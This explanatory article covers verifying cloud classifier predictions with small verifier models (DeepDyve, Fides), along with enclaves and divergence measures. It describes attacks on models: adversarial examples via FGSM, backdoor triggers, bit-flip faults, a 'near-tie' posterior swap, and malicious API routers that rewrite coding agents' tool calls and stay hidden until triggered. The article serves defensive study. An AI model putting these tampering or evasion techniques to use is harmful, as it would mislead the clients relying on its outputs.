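# Checking a cloud model's predictions with a smaller verifier model

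## What can go wrong with a prediction from someone else's server?

In machine learning as a service, a provider runs a trained model on a server, and customers send it inputs over a network and receive predictions. Customers don't have to buy the hardware to run the model, but they have no direct way to know how the server produced a prediction.

Cryptographic proofs and full recomputation are strict ways to check a prediction, but they take a lot of computation for large models. A proposed method that needs less computation runs a much smaller model, the *verifier model*, on the same input in a protected place and compares its output with that of the large deployed model, the *service model*. Unusual disagreement suggests that something has altered the answer.

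### One request, from camera to answer

Suppose a car photographs a road sign and sends the picture to a nearby server, where a service model classifies it. The car is the client, the company that trained the model is the model provider, and the server's owner is the server operator. The provider and operator are often the same company, but *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2023) starts from the case where they are different. Trusted providers place their models on third-party servers close to clients to reduce delay. A server may be just another customer's laptop, whose owner is paid for its use. The client trusts the provider but has little reason to trust the operator.

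The service model here is a *classifier*, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes a raw score z for every class, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a model scores three classes: 4.0 for "stop", 1.5 for "yield" and 0.5 for "speed limit". The exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so softmax gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Most clients act only on the class with the largest value.

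Security researchers call the whole vector the *posterior*, which is a loose use of the word. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is the distribution that results from updating a prior with evidence. Here nobody specifies a prior, and predictions with a score of 0.90 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. The vector still carries more information than the label, because it also shows how the model ranked the other classes.

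Network encryption protects the picture on its way to the server and the posterior on its way back. On the server, software under the operator's control loads the picture into memory, feeds it to the service model and collects the result. The operator, or an intruder who has gained the operator's privileges, can intervene at any of these steps.

### Five ways for the answer to change

The crudest way for an operator to tamper with a prediction is to edit the probabilities the model outputs. For example, the model runs properly and gives "stop" a probability of 0.90, but the operator swaps the values for "stop" and "yield", so the client receives 0.90 for "yield". Nothing in the reply shows the edit. Kumar and colleagues call this prediction switching.

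An operator can also leave the output alone and alter the input. Small, calculated changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can push a classifier into a wrong class, and a picture with such changes is an *adversarial example*. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true label, θ the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and J a measure of the model's error. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error, and the method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. An operator who has the weights can compute this exactly. A sticker on the sign itself, however, changes the picture before the client sends it, so the verifier model receives the same altered picture as the service model and may well make the same mistake.

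An attacker can also target the model's weights. A *backdoor*, or Trojan, is behaviour planted in a model so that a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, causes a wrong answer. According to Kumar and colleagues, the attacker can train the service model on poisoned pictures that contain the trigger, or attach extra layers that respond to it. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, that the same trigger can be added to any input. For example, a yellow square in one corner might make the classifier label every sign as a speed limit. The classifier can still behave normally without the square, in which case a test on ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

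An operator can substitute a cheaper model for the large one its customers pay for and keep the difference. The operator isn't trying to produce wrong answers, and most of the answers may be right. Kumar and colleagues tested their system, Fides, against edited posteriors, adversarial examples and backdoors, but substitution is not among the attacks they describe. It seems hard for a small verifier to detect, since the cheaper model may resemble the verifier at least as closely as the service model does.

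Finally, the hardware can make an error. Memory and processing units occasionally flip a bit, for instance when an alpha particle strikes them. Attackers can also cause flips with voltage glitches or with *rowhammer*, which accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), which presents a system for catching such errors with a small checker network, cites an earlier attack that cut the accuracy of an image classifier, ResNet-18, from 68.9% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits. The attackers had searched for the most damaging bits, so this is a worst case and doesn't show how much damage stray radiation does.

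A *fault* is a hardware error, accidental or induced, that changes a prediction. *Tampering* is a deliberate change to the input, the weights, the computation or the returned output. DeepDyve addresses faults and Fides addresses tampering.

### Promised, plausible, correct

A client who doubts an answer may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Was the promised computation run? This asks whether the agreed model processed the client's own input without error, and whether its output came back unchanged. All five alterations break this promise.
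2. Is the output plausible? This asks whether a competent model could reasonably return such a posterior for such an input.
3. Is the output correct? This asks whether the sign really is a stop sign.

Whether a service ran the promised model is a separate question from whether its prediction is correct. The service can run the promised model and still misread a muddy road sign, or it can substitute a cheaper model that reads a clean sign correctly. If a photograph is so blurred that "stop" and "yield" both look reasonable, the operator can swap one for the other and the result will still be plausible.

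A small verifier checks whether the service model's prediction is plausible. It does not repeat the service model's computation, so it cannot show that the computation took place. It also cannot reliably determine whether the prediction is correct, because it is usually the less accurate of the two models. The client uses the verifier's own prediction to infer, with some chance of error, whether the service model's prediction has been altered.

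DeepDyve and Fides both judge a prediction against what the service model would return if nothing interfered with it, rather than against the truth. DeepDyve counts an attack as successful when the output class differs from the one the model would give without an attack. In Fides's formal game, a benign answer is whatever the service model itself returns for the input, including honest mistakes. Fides uses "integrity" to mean freedom from malicious alteration, whereas Chandrasekaran and colleagues use it to mean the correctness of a system's outputs.

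Special hardware can provide a more direct check that the server ran the promised computation. An *enclave* is an isolated region of a processor whose code and data even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, so a distant client can identify the program inside, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave and issues an *attestation*, a signed document that contains the hash. The client checks the signature, which traces back to the hardware's maker, and compares the hash with the value it expects.

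Attestation identifies a program but doesn't measure its quality, so an enclave holding a backdoored model will still produce a valid attestation. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. A client would need a verifier much less if the whole service model ran in an enclave, but Kumar and colleagues consider existing enclave-based designs too slow for real-time use with complex models. Fides runs only the verifier model in the enclave and leaves the service model outside, where the operator can access it.

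### Evidence from language models

The best recent evidence that intermediaries alter answers, or swap the model that produces them, comes from field studies of language models. DeepDyve and Fides were built for classifiers and tested mainly on standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The field studies therefore show that the worry is reasonable, but they don't show how often anyone tampers with image classification or whether a small verifier would have caught the problems they found.

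*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examines *API routers*, services that accept a customer's request and pass it on to one of several model companies. A router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the model company, so it can read every request and reply. Routers also form chains, in which a reseller buys from an aggregator that buys from another, and the customer chooses only the first router. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They focused on coding agents, programs that let a language model work on software by issuing *tool calls*, which are instructions to run a command or install a package. An attacker who alters a tool call can take over the developer's computer.

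*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the procedure, drawing on the full paper. The researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it inside a sandbox, and executed every tool call it returned while monitoring the network, files and running processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as malicious in this sense only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. Nine routers did so, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones hid the behaviour. One began only after 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go.

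Nine in 428 is about 2%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of altered answers in general, because the sample came from the low-priced end of the market and left out enterprise services. For the routers in the sample, the count is a minimum, since the tests would have missed any router whose trigger they never activated. A follow-up paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), adds that the count covers only routers, not the agents that receive the manipulated replies. Liu and colleagues did examine four popular agent programs, using a malicious router they built. None of the four checked whether a reply matched the model's output, though a permission prompt could still have stopped the command from running.

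The researchers also planted login credentials in the traffic, and those sent through seventeen of the free routers were later used. This is theft rather than alteration. A larger case from November 2026 also involved theft. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put traceable fake secrets into two million prompts and found breaches at three providers that host AI models. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The attackers copied prompts, and the case is no evidence that they changed any answers, but it shows that an honest operator may not control its own server.

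A provider may substitute a different model for the one it sells. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that sell access to well-known proprietary models, including in regions the official companies do not serve. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. A fingerprinting tool sent each endpoint a set of crafted questions and compared the replies with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, meaning that the closest match was a different model from the one on sale, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly. On six test endpoints that the researchers built, half of them dishonest, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.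 At that rate, false alarms would explain about one failure among the 24 endpoints, though conditions in the field are probably harder than in a laboratory.

The audit also shows that checking whether a service ran the promised computation is different from checking whether its answers are correct. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through all three shadow APIs, yet the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash each time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning budget to save money. When two of the services claimed to run OpenAI's GPT-5, the fingerprint pointed to GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model, but scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A separate statistical test confirmed that both services' replies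 differed from the official ones. A model that small is very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics, so the fingerprinting tool probably detected a real difference but misidentified the model.

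## How does a small model check a large one, step by step?

DeepDyve and Fides both run a verifier model beside the service model. DeepDyve compares only the two models' labels and runs the service model again if they differ. Fides sends both models' posteriors to the client's device, where a detector checks whether the answer looks suspicious.

### DeepDyve runs the large model again

Li and colleagues borrowed their idea from processor design, where a simple core can check the results of a complex one. The simple core computes exactly the same results, so any difference means an error. A small neural network only approximates a large one, so a difference may mean nothing. DeepDyve's procedure allows for this:

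1. The service model and the verifier model both classify the input.
2. A comparator checks whether the labels match. If they do, the system accepts the label.
3. If they don't, the service model classifies the same input again.
4. The system accepts the new label, whether or not it matches the verifier's.

The verifier, which is usually less accurate than the service model, never overrules it. The verifier's label is used only to decide whether a second run is worth the computation. The table shows what happens to a picture of a stop sign in five situations.

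| Situation | First run | Verifier | Second run | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, models agree | stop | stop | none | stop |
| No fault, verifier misreads the sign | stop | yield | stop | stop |
| Fault in the first run only | yield | stop | stop | stop |
| Fault, and verifier makes the same error | yield | yield | none | yield |
| Server alters every answer | yield | stop | yield | yield |

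The second row shows why DeepDyve has no false alarms at the system level. Even with no fault present, the two models gave different labels for 8.38% of inputs on CIFAR-10 and 24.18% on CIFAR-100. Each mismatch triggers a second run, but a fault-free service model returns the same label both times, so the answer doesn't change. A fault in the verifier leaves the answer unchanged for the same reason. Li and colleagues therefore report a false alarm rate of exactly zero for the whole system, not for the comparator inside it.

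The procedure assumes that the same fault will not occur in two consecutive runs. Li and colleagues argue that natural faults are rare, so an immediate repeat is very unlikely, and that a rowhammer attack takes several minutes to prepare, while a classifier processes a picture in a moment.

The argument works for a temporary error in a calculation but is weaker for an error in the stored weights. A flipped bit there stays flipped until something rewrites that memory, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat the attack before the second run. The service model would make the same mistake again and DeepDyve would accept it. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026), which presents a later system for catching faults in image classifiers, recommends reloading the parameters before running the model again. That would fix the problem as long as the copy they are reloaded from is clean.

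The assumption fails completely when the server is dishonest. An operator who has installed a backdoored model, or who edits every posterior before returning it, will produce the same wrong answer on the second run. The comparator detects the mismatch, but the procedure then discards that information. DeepDyve can't treat a repeated mismatch as proof of tampering, because the two models can also disagree on both runs when the server is honest. A sudden rise in the share of mismatches over many inputs would be informative, but DeepDyve checks each input separately.

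Li and colleagues had in mind a comparator running on a device such as a car's computer, where the owner wants correct answers and any attacker is an outsider. On a rented server, the operator could switch the comparator off. They suggest that a secure enclave could protect the verifier with reasonable overhead because it is so small, and Fides is built around that arrangement.

### What DeepDyve caught

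Li and colleagues tested DeepDyve on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a German set of traffic signs with 43 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals. The service models were ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, for the two CIFAR sets, the smaller ResNet-34 for the traffic signs, and WideResNet-101 for Tiny-ImageNet. All stored their weights as 8-bit integers.

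To create random faults, the researchers flipped randomly chosen bits in a service model and then gave it one randomly chosen picture. To create targeted faults, they used the bit-flip attack described earlier. *Coverage* is the share of failures that DeepDyve detects, where a failure is a fault that changes the service model's label.

They compared DeepDyve with *threshold checking*, an older method that needs very little computation. Threshold checking records the smallest and largest values that each layer of the network produces on the training pictures, and raises an alarm if a later value falls outside that range by more than a tenth. The table gives the coverage of both methods when all misclassifications count equally.

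| Images | Random faults: DeepDyve | Random faults: thresholds | Targeted faults: DeepDyve | Targeted faults: thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.94% | 9.12% | 97.85% | 44.48% |
| Traffic signs | 94.93% | 3.15% | 99.21% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.79% | 13.01% | 99.63% | 98.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 82.98% | 12.65% | 99.98% | 99.92% |

DeepDyve catches far more random faults than threshold checking does. Threshold checking relies on faults producing abnormally large values, which can happen when a model stores its numbers in floating-point format. In 8-bit models, most values stay within the normal range even when the answer is wrong. For targeted faults, the results vary by dataset. Threshold checking caught nearly as many as DeepDyve on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where DeepDyve needed 27% and 37% extra computation, but it caught almost none on the traffic signs.

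The figures for random faults are probably uncertain by several percentage points. Checkers with the same computational overhead have different coverage in another table of the same paper: 98.15% on traffic signs, 74.33% on CIFAR-100 and 78.02% on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

DeepDyve misses 24% of random failures on CIFAR-10, even though the two models disagree on only 8% of undamaged inputs. It misses a failure when the verifier gives the same wrong label as the faulty large model. Coverage would be close to the verifier's accuracy if faults pushed pictures evenly into the wrong classes, but some confusions are more common than others. In several million simulated faults on CIFAR-10, the most frequent was between cats and dogs, and a fault that turns "cat" into "dog" escapes if the verifier also mistakes the cat for a dog. Random faults probably change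 the labels mainly of pictures that were already hard to classify, which a small model also tends to get wrong. Li and colleagues found that targeted flips change the values inside the network more than random flips do. Such flips may well push even easy pictures into unlikely classes, which the verifier would rarely choose.

The verifier also misses some faults by design. To save reruns, Li and colleagues let it treat some easily confused classes as one, such as "pet" for cats and dogs. DeepDyve then can't detect a fault that changes a prediction from one class in the group to another. Li and colleagues choose which classes to merge partly by *risk*, the harm that confusing them would do. Mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign causes little trouble, but the reverse may cause a crash.

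The paper also uses risk in its best-known claim, that DeepDyve removes 90% of the risk for about 10% extra computation. One result that fits this claim comes from a test on CIFAR-100 in which the researchers gave no weight to the 75% of classes where the service model was least precise. DeepDyve then covered 90.66% of the remaining risk with 9.88% overhead. This weighting is reasonable if only some classes matter for safety, but the unweighted figures are more useful to a client who cares about every answer.

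An attacker, or bad luck, could also damage both models at once. Let pᵢ be the probability that the faulty service model outputs class i, and qᵢ the same probability for the faulty verifier. If the faults are random and independent, the probability that the two outputs match is

P = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Li and colleagues estimate that when both models fail on the same input, which is rare, they give the same wrong label 8.9% of the time for CIFAR-10, 2.77% for the traffic signs, 0.87% for CIFAR-100 and 0.49% for Tiny-ImageNet. These values are close to one divided by the number of classes, which is roughly what evenly spread errors would give. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the faults and so make both models give the same wrong label.

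### Fides puts the small model in an enclave

Fides makes the opposite assumption about the server. Kumar and colleagues assume that the operator has full access to the service model, including its architecture and weights, and knows how the defence works. Only the enclave is inaccessible to the operator, so the protocol has to get the client's picture into the enclave and the posterior back out without the operator tampering with either.

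The model provider trains the service model, a smaller verifier that imitates it, and the detector that clients will use. To offer the service, a server contacts the provider and describes its resources, such as memory and bandwidth. The provider then sends a package with the service model, an encrypted copy of the verifier, and configuration files that the processor uses to check what the enclave loads.

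The server starts an enclave and loads the encrypted verifier into it without the decryption key. The enclave then connects to the provider using *RA-TLS*, which combines attestation with the encryption used for ordinary secure web traffic. Once the provider has confirmed that it is connected to the right program in a genuine enclave, it sends the key over this connection. The operator holds only the encrypted verifier, so it cannot replace it with a doctored one. Keeping the verifier secret matters less than preventing this replacement, since Kumar and colleagues allow for an attacker who trains a similar verifier independently.

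Clients also need a way to recognise the enclave. When they download the application, the provider gives them the detector and a list of values to expect in the attestation: a hash of the enclave's program, the identity of whoever signed it, a product number and a security version.

To classify a road sign, the car from the earlier example first opens an RA-TLS connection to the enclave and checks the attestation. Without this check, the operator could run an ordinary program that impersonates the enclave and returns whatever posterior makes the service model's answer look normal.

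The car then sends the picture to the enclave, which decrypts it, passes a copy to the service model outside and runs the verifier on its own copy. The picture goes to the enclave first because the operator's software could otherwise add an adversarial change and forward the altered picture to both models, which might then make the same mistake and agree. The operator can still alter the service model's copy, but the verifier works from the original. Kumar and colleagues also describe a variant in which the client sends the picture to both models over separate connections. This should protect the verifier's input equally well, but the client has to upload the picture twice. They used the enclave-first route in their experiments.

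Both posteriors go back to the client. The verifier's travels through the RA-TLS connection, so the operator can't edit it along the way. The service model's posterior can travel over a secure or an insecure connection. Even a secure connection wouldn't guarantee that this posterior is unaltered, because the operator could change it before sending it. If someone on the network alters it instead, the client has the same evidence of tampering, an unexpected difference between the two posteriors.

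In the last step, the client's device runs the detector, a small neural network that takes the two posteriors, or a measure of the difference between them, and outputs a verdict. If the server ran the detector in its ordinary memory, the operator could change the verdict to "not tampered".

Kumar and colleagues assume that the operator can't interrupt the verifier, but the owner of a machine can turn it off or block the enclave's replies. The client would detect that the verifier's posterior was missing and could refuse the answer, but it would not get a checked prediction. Fides also doesn't hide the picture from the operator, because the service model needs it in readable form. Both limits are deliberate, as Fides is meant to protect the integrity of predictions, not their availability or privacy.

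More seriously, the client has to trust the provider, which trains both models and the detector and supplies the values used in attestation. A provider that quietly sold a cheaper service model could train the verifier to match it, and the client would see no unusual disagreement. When the provider and operator are the same company, Fides could still help expose an intruder on the server, but it offers little protection against the company itself.

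### After a mismatch

When the two labels differ, DeepDyve always runs the service model again. In Fides, a detector may classify the difference as one that arose without tampering and let the service model's answer stand. If the detector mistakes such a difference for tampering, the client rejects a good answer. DeepDyve avoids these false alarms because it reruns the model without classifying the answer as tampered with.

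Asking the same server again would be of little use after an alarm in Fides, for the reason given above: a dishonest operator can repeat the alteration. Instead, Fides uses another small network on the client's device to work out what the answer should have been. Kumar and colleagues call this re-classification. The network doesn't choose among the ten or a thousand classes of the original task. It chooses among five descriptions of how the two models would have done without the attack:

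- both were right;
- only the service model was right;
- only the verifier was right;
- both were wrong, with different labels;
- both were wrong, with the same label.

If the network predicts that both models were right, or that only the verifier was, the client can use the verifier's label, which it received through the protected connection. If only the service model was right, the correct label was in the posterior that the operator has since altered. The client might guess that label from the second-highest value if the operator only swapped two classes, but in general the client cannot recover it. If both models were wrong, neither produced the correct label. Re-classification therefore mostly helps the client decide when to use the smaller model's label. Its average accuracy was 80%, counting only attacks the detector had already caught.

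The two responses suit different clients. DeepDyve always gives the user an answer from the large model but never reports whether a fault occurred. Fides warns the user that something is probably wrong, but the user may then have only the small model's answer, or no usable answer. After an alarm, a cautious client could send the picture to another operator's server, though a moving car may not have time to do this.

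### Later work

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DeepDyve or Fides, or a system that directly extends either. The results above therefore come from the developers' own tests. Kumar and colleagues have released the code for Fides, so other groups could repeat its experiments.

The most similar recent method is probably ESupNNet. Its small network takes only the service model's raw scores as input and checks them for patterns that don't fit the predicted class. It doesn't classify the picture itself. Cano-Páez and colleagues give the example of a handwritten five that a damaged classifier labeled a seven. For real sevens, the classifier normally gives "six" its lowest score, but here "six" was among the highest. Apart from the top score, the scores still resembled the pattern for a five.

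Cano-Páez and colleagues tested the method on five image classifiers, three trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The small network had at most about 1% as many parameters as the classifier it checked. It detected between 91% and 95% of the misclassifications caused by single flipped bits, with false alarm rates from 2.6% to 12%. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 was higher than DeepDyve's 76% for random faults, but the classifiers and number formats were different, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The researchers used only images that the undamaged classifier labels correctly, so the false alarm rates exclude its ordinary mistakes, which may also have unusual scores.

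This design is attractive for detecting hardware faults but much weaker against a dishonest operator. The small network doesn't take the picture as input, so an operator could return a normal posterior for a different picture and the scores would not reveal the switch. Fides runs its verifier on the client's input, so it has a chance of detecting the switch.

Research on flipped bits now includes language models, whose weights are harder to reload. *BitFlipScope* (2025) notes that storage and network speed often limit how quickly a system can restore such a large model. If a clean copy is available, the method compares its internal activity with the damaged model's to find the damaged layers, then checks only a small part of the weights in detail. *LM-Fix* (2025) detects and repairs flips using the language model's own internal structure, without a smaller verifier model.

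For outsourced language models, some recent proposals compare the provider's output with a trusted run of the same model. *DiFR* (2025) does this for a random sample of outputs to reduce computation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also checks samples, using a separate server that must run its code as specified, and lists enclaves among the ways to ensure this. Both methods need access to the full model, which customers of a closed service don't have. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security in this market, lists an efficient way to verify the identity of a closed model as an open problem.

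## How is agreement between two posteriors measured?

Fides compares whole posteriors, not just labels, so it needs a *divergence*, a number that measures how far apart two posteriors are. Statisticians have defined many divergences, and some alterations are easier to detect with one than with another.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose the verifier in the earlier road-sign example gives "stop" a probability of 0.80, "yield" 0.15 and "speed limit" 0.05. The table shows three posteriors that the car might receive from the server.

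| Reply | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | stop |
| Top two values swapped | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | yield |
| Near-tie | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.03 | yield |

Kumar and colleagues describe a subtler form of prediction switching called the near-tie. The operator averages the two highest probabilities, then sets the wrong class's probability slightly above that average and the right class's slightly below it. They suggest a shift of 0.01% of the average, which is too small to show in the table.

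Comparing labels can't distinguish the swapped reply from the near-tie, because both have the same label. It also can't show how close a decision was. The posteriors (0.49, 0.48, 0.03) and (0.48, 0.49, 0.03) are almost identical but have different labels. A reply of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has the same label as the verifier's posterior, although the service model is far less confident.

Kumar and colleagues criticise older schemes that run several models but compare only their top classes. They argue that the probabilities of the wrong classes also reflect what a model has learned, such as which signs it treats as similar. Two models trained on similar data should therefore give these classes similar probabilities too.

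### Differences in probability

Let p be the service model's posterior and q the verifier's, with pᵢ and qᵢ the probabilities of class i. The simplest measure is *label agreement*, which is 1 if pᵢ and qᵢ are largest for the same class and 0 otherwise. Its average over many inputs is the share of inputs on which the two models' labels match.

*Total variation* uses every class. It adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

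TV(p, q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

The sum before halving is the *L1 distance*, which runs from 0 to 2, so total variation runs from 0 to 1. For the honest answer, the differences are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, so the total variation is 0.10. It is 0.75 for the swapped reply and 0.335 for the near-tie.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes total variation as the smallest share of probability that has to move between classes to make the two distributions equal. Turning the honest answer into the verifier's posterior takes 0.10 of the probability from "stop" and moves 0.08 to "yield" and 0.02 to "speed limit". The formula works for any list of outcomes, including the possible next words of a language model.

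### Ratios of probability

In total variation, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.051, although the second is about fiftyfold. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, depends on ratios instead:

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ)

It is 0 for identical posteriors and has no upper limit. It also depends on which posterior comes first. For the swapped reply, KL(p‖q) is 1.43 and KL(q‖p) is 1.71. The *Jeffreys divergence* removes this dependence by averaging the two:

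J(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖q) + ½ KL(q‖p)

For the three replies it is about 0.04, 1.57 and 0.28. Some papers, including *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019), leave out the factors of one half. Their values are twice as large, so a threshold from one paper may be wrong by a factor of two in another.

Kumar and colleagues call the Jeffreys divergence bounded and normalized, but this is a mistake. Nielsen points out that it has no upper bound. Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound*, worked out how small and how large it can be for a given total variation. The smallest possible value is

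TV · ln((1 + TV) / (1 − TV))

and there is no largest one. At a total variation of 0.75, the Jeffreys divergence is at least 1.46, so the swapped reply is close to the minimum.

Suppose there are two classes and each model gives a different one probability 1 − δ, where δ is small. The Jeffreys divergence is then (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ). It rises from 4.5 when δ is one in a hundred to 13.8 when δ is one in a million, while total variation rises only from 0.98 to almost 1. If a computer rounds one of the small probabilities to zero, the divergence becomes infinite. The error in the description doesn't invalidate Fides's measurements, but it could lead readers to treat the values as scores on a fixed scale.

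The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* does have an upper bound. According to *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010), Lin introduced it in 1991 to get around this problem. It compares each posterior with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Each pᵢ is at most twice the corresponding mᵢ, so no ratio inside the logarithm exceeds 2, and the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that this bound holds even when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the other.

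The last measure in this family is *cross-entropy*, which is also a common measure of error in training classifiers:

H(p, q) = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + pₙ ln qₙ)

Cross-entropy equals KL(p‖q) plus the *entropy* of p, a measure of how spread out p is, so it mixes disagreement with uncertainty. The honest answer has a cross-entropy of 0.42. If the service model returned exactly the verifier's posterior, the cross-entropy would be higher, at 0.61, because that posterior is less certain. Kumar and colleagues found that a version of Fides's detector that takes only cross-entropy as input was about as accurate as one that takes both full posteriors.

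### Wasserstein distance and the order of the classes

Kumar and colleagues also measured the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, to show that their results didn't depend on one choice of divergence. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

Someone first has to decide how far apart the classes are. A common choice is to number them and use the difference between the numbers. The distance then has a simple form, which *Deep Ordinal Regression using Optimal Transport Loss and Unimodal Output Probabilities* (2020) gives as the L1 distance between running totals:

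W(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₙ − Qₙ|

Here Pᵢ is the sum of the first i probabilities in p, and Qᵢ is the same sum for q. The largest possible value is n − 1, which occurs when one posterior puts all its probability on the first item in the list and the other puts all of its probability on the last.

This makes sense for classes with a natural order. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives age ranges as an example, since mistaking a child for a pensioner is a larger error than mistaking a child for a teenager. Road signs have no such order. If the classes are listed as "stop", "yield", "speed limit", the distance between the swapped reply and the verifier's posterior is 0.75. If "speed limit" comes second and "yield" third, the distance is 1.48, although neither posterior has changed.

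The same problem affects standard image collections. In CIFAR-10's usual alphabetical numbering, automobiles are number 1 and trucks number 9, so confusing these two similar classes produces a Wasserstein distance eight times as large as confusing a truck with a ship. Williams and colleagues consider the Wasserstein distance unsuitable for unordered categories. They note that total variation is the special case of this distance in which all different classes are equally far apart, which makes it the natural replacement.

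Kumar and colleagues don't say what distance between classes they used. Their average distance after an attack on CIFAR-10 is 2.73, which is possible only if some classes are more than one unit apart, so they probably used the difference between class numbers. This may explain an odd result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The average distance for the EfficientNet pair was 38.79 even when the two models agreed and nobody had tampered with the answer, compared with 1.25 for ResNet. Small amounts of probability spread across 1,000 numbered classes can add up to a large distance.

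The table gives each measure for the three replies, using natural logarithms.

| Measure | Range | Honest | Swapped | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.335 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0 to ∞ | 0.04 | 1.43 | 0.31 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0 to ∞ | 0.05 | 1.71 | 0.25 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to ∞ | 0.04 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
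| Cross-entropy H(p, q) | 0 to ∞ | 0.42 | 1.81 | 1.12 |
| Wasserstein-1, "yield" listed second | 0 to 2 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.335 |
| Wasserstein-1, "yield" listed third | 0 to 2 | 0.18 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

Every divergence ranks the three replies in the same order. The near-tie is always closer to the verifier's posterior than the plain swap, so it is harder to distinguish from an honest difference.

### Feature squeezing and MagNet

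Researchers were comparing posteriors to detect attacks several years before Fides. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) detects adversarial examples by running the same classifier on a picture as received and on a simplified copy with fewer colours or smoother detail. Simplifying an ordinary picture should barely change the posterior, but it can erase the small pixel changes that make an adversarial example work. The system rejects the picture if the L1 distance between the two posteriors exceeds a threshold.

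Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary pictures, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. They tested the method on up to eleven kinds of attack, none of them adapted to the defence. The best combinations of simplified copies caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet.

The thresholds varied far more than the detection rates. They were 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet, where the maximum is 2. A threshold suited to digits would therefore reject many ordinary photographs.

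A companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), suggests one reason. Its detector wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary pictures on MNIST but 20% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier was only 78% accurate, and the researchers believe its predictions were unstable even on ordinary pictures. An inaccurate verifier could cause similar false alarms in Fides.

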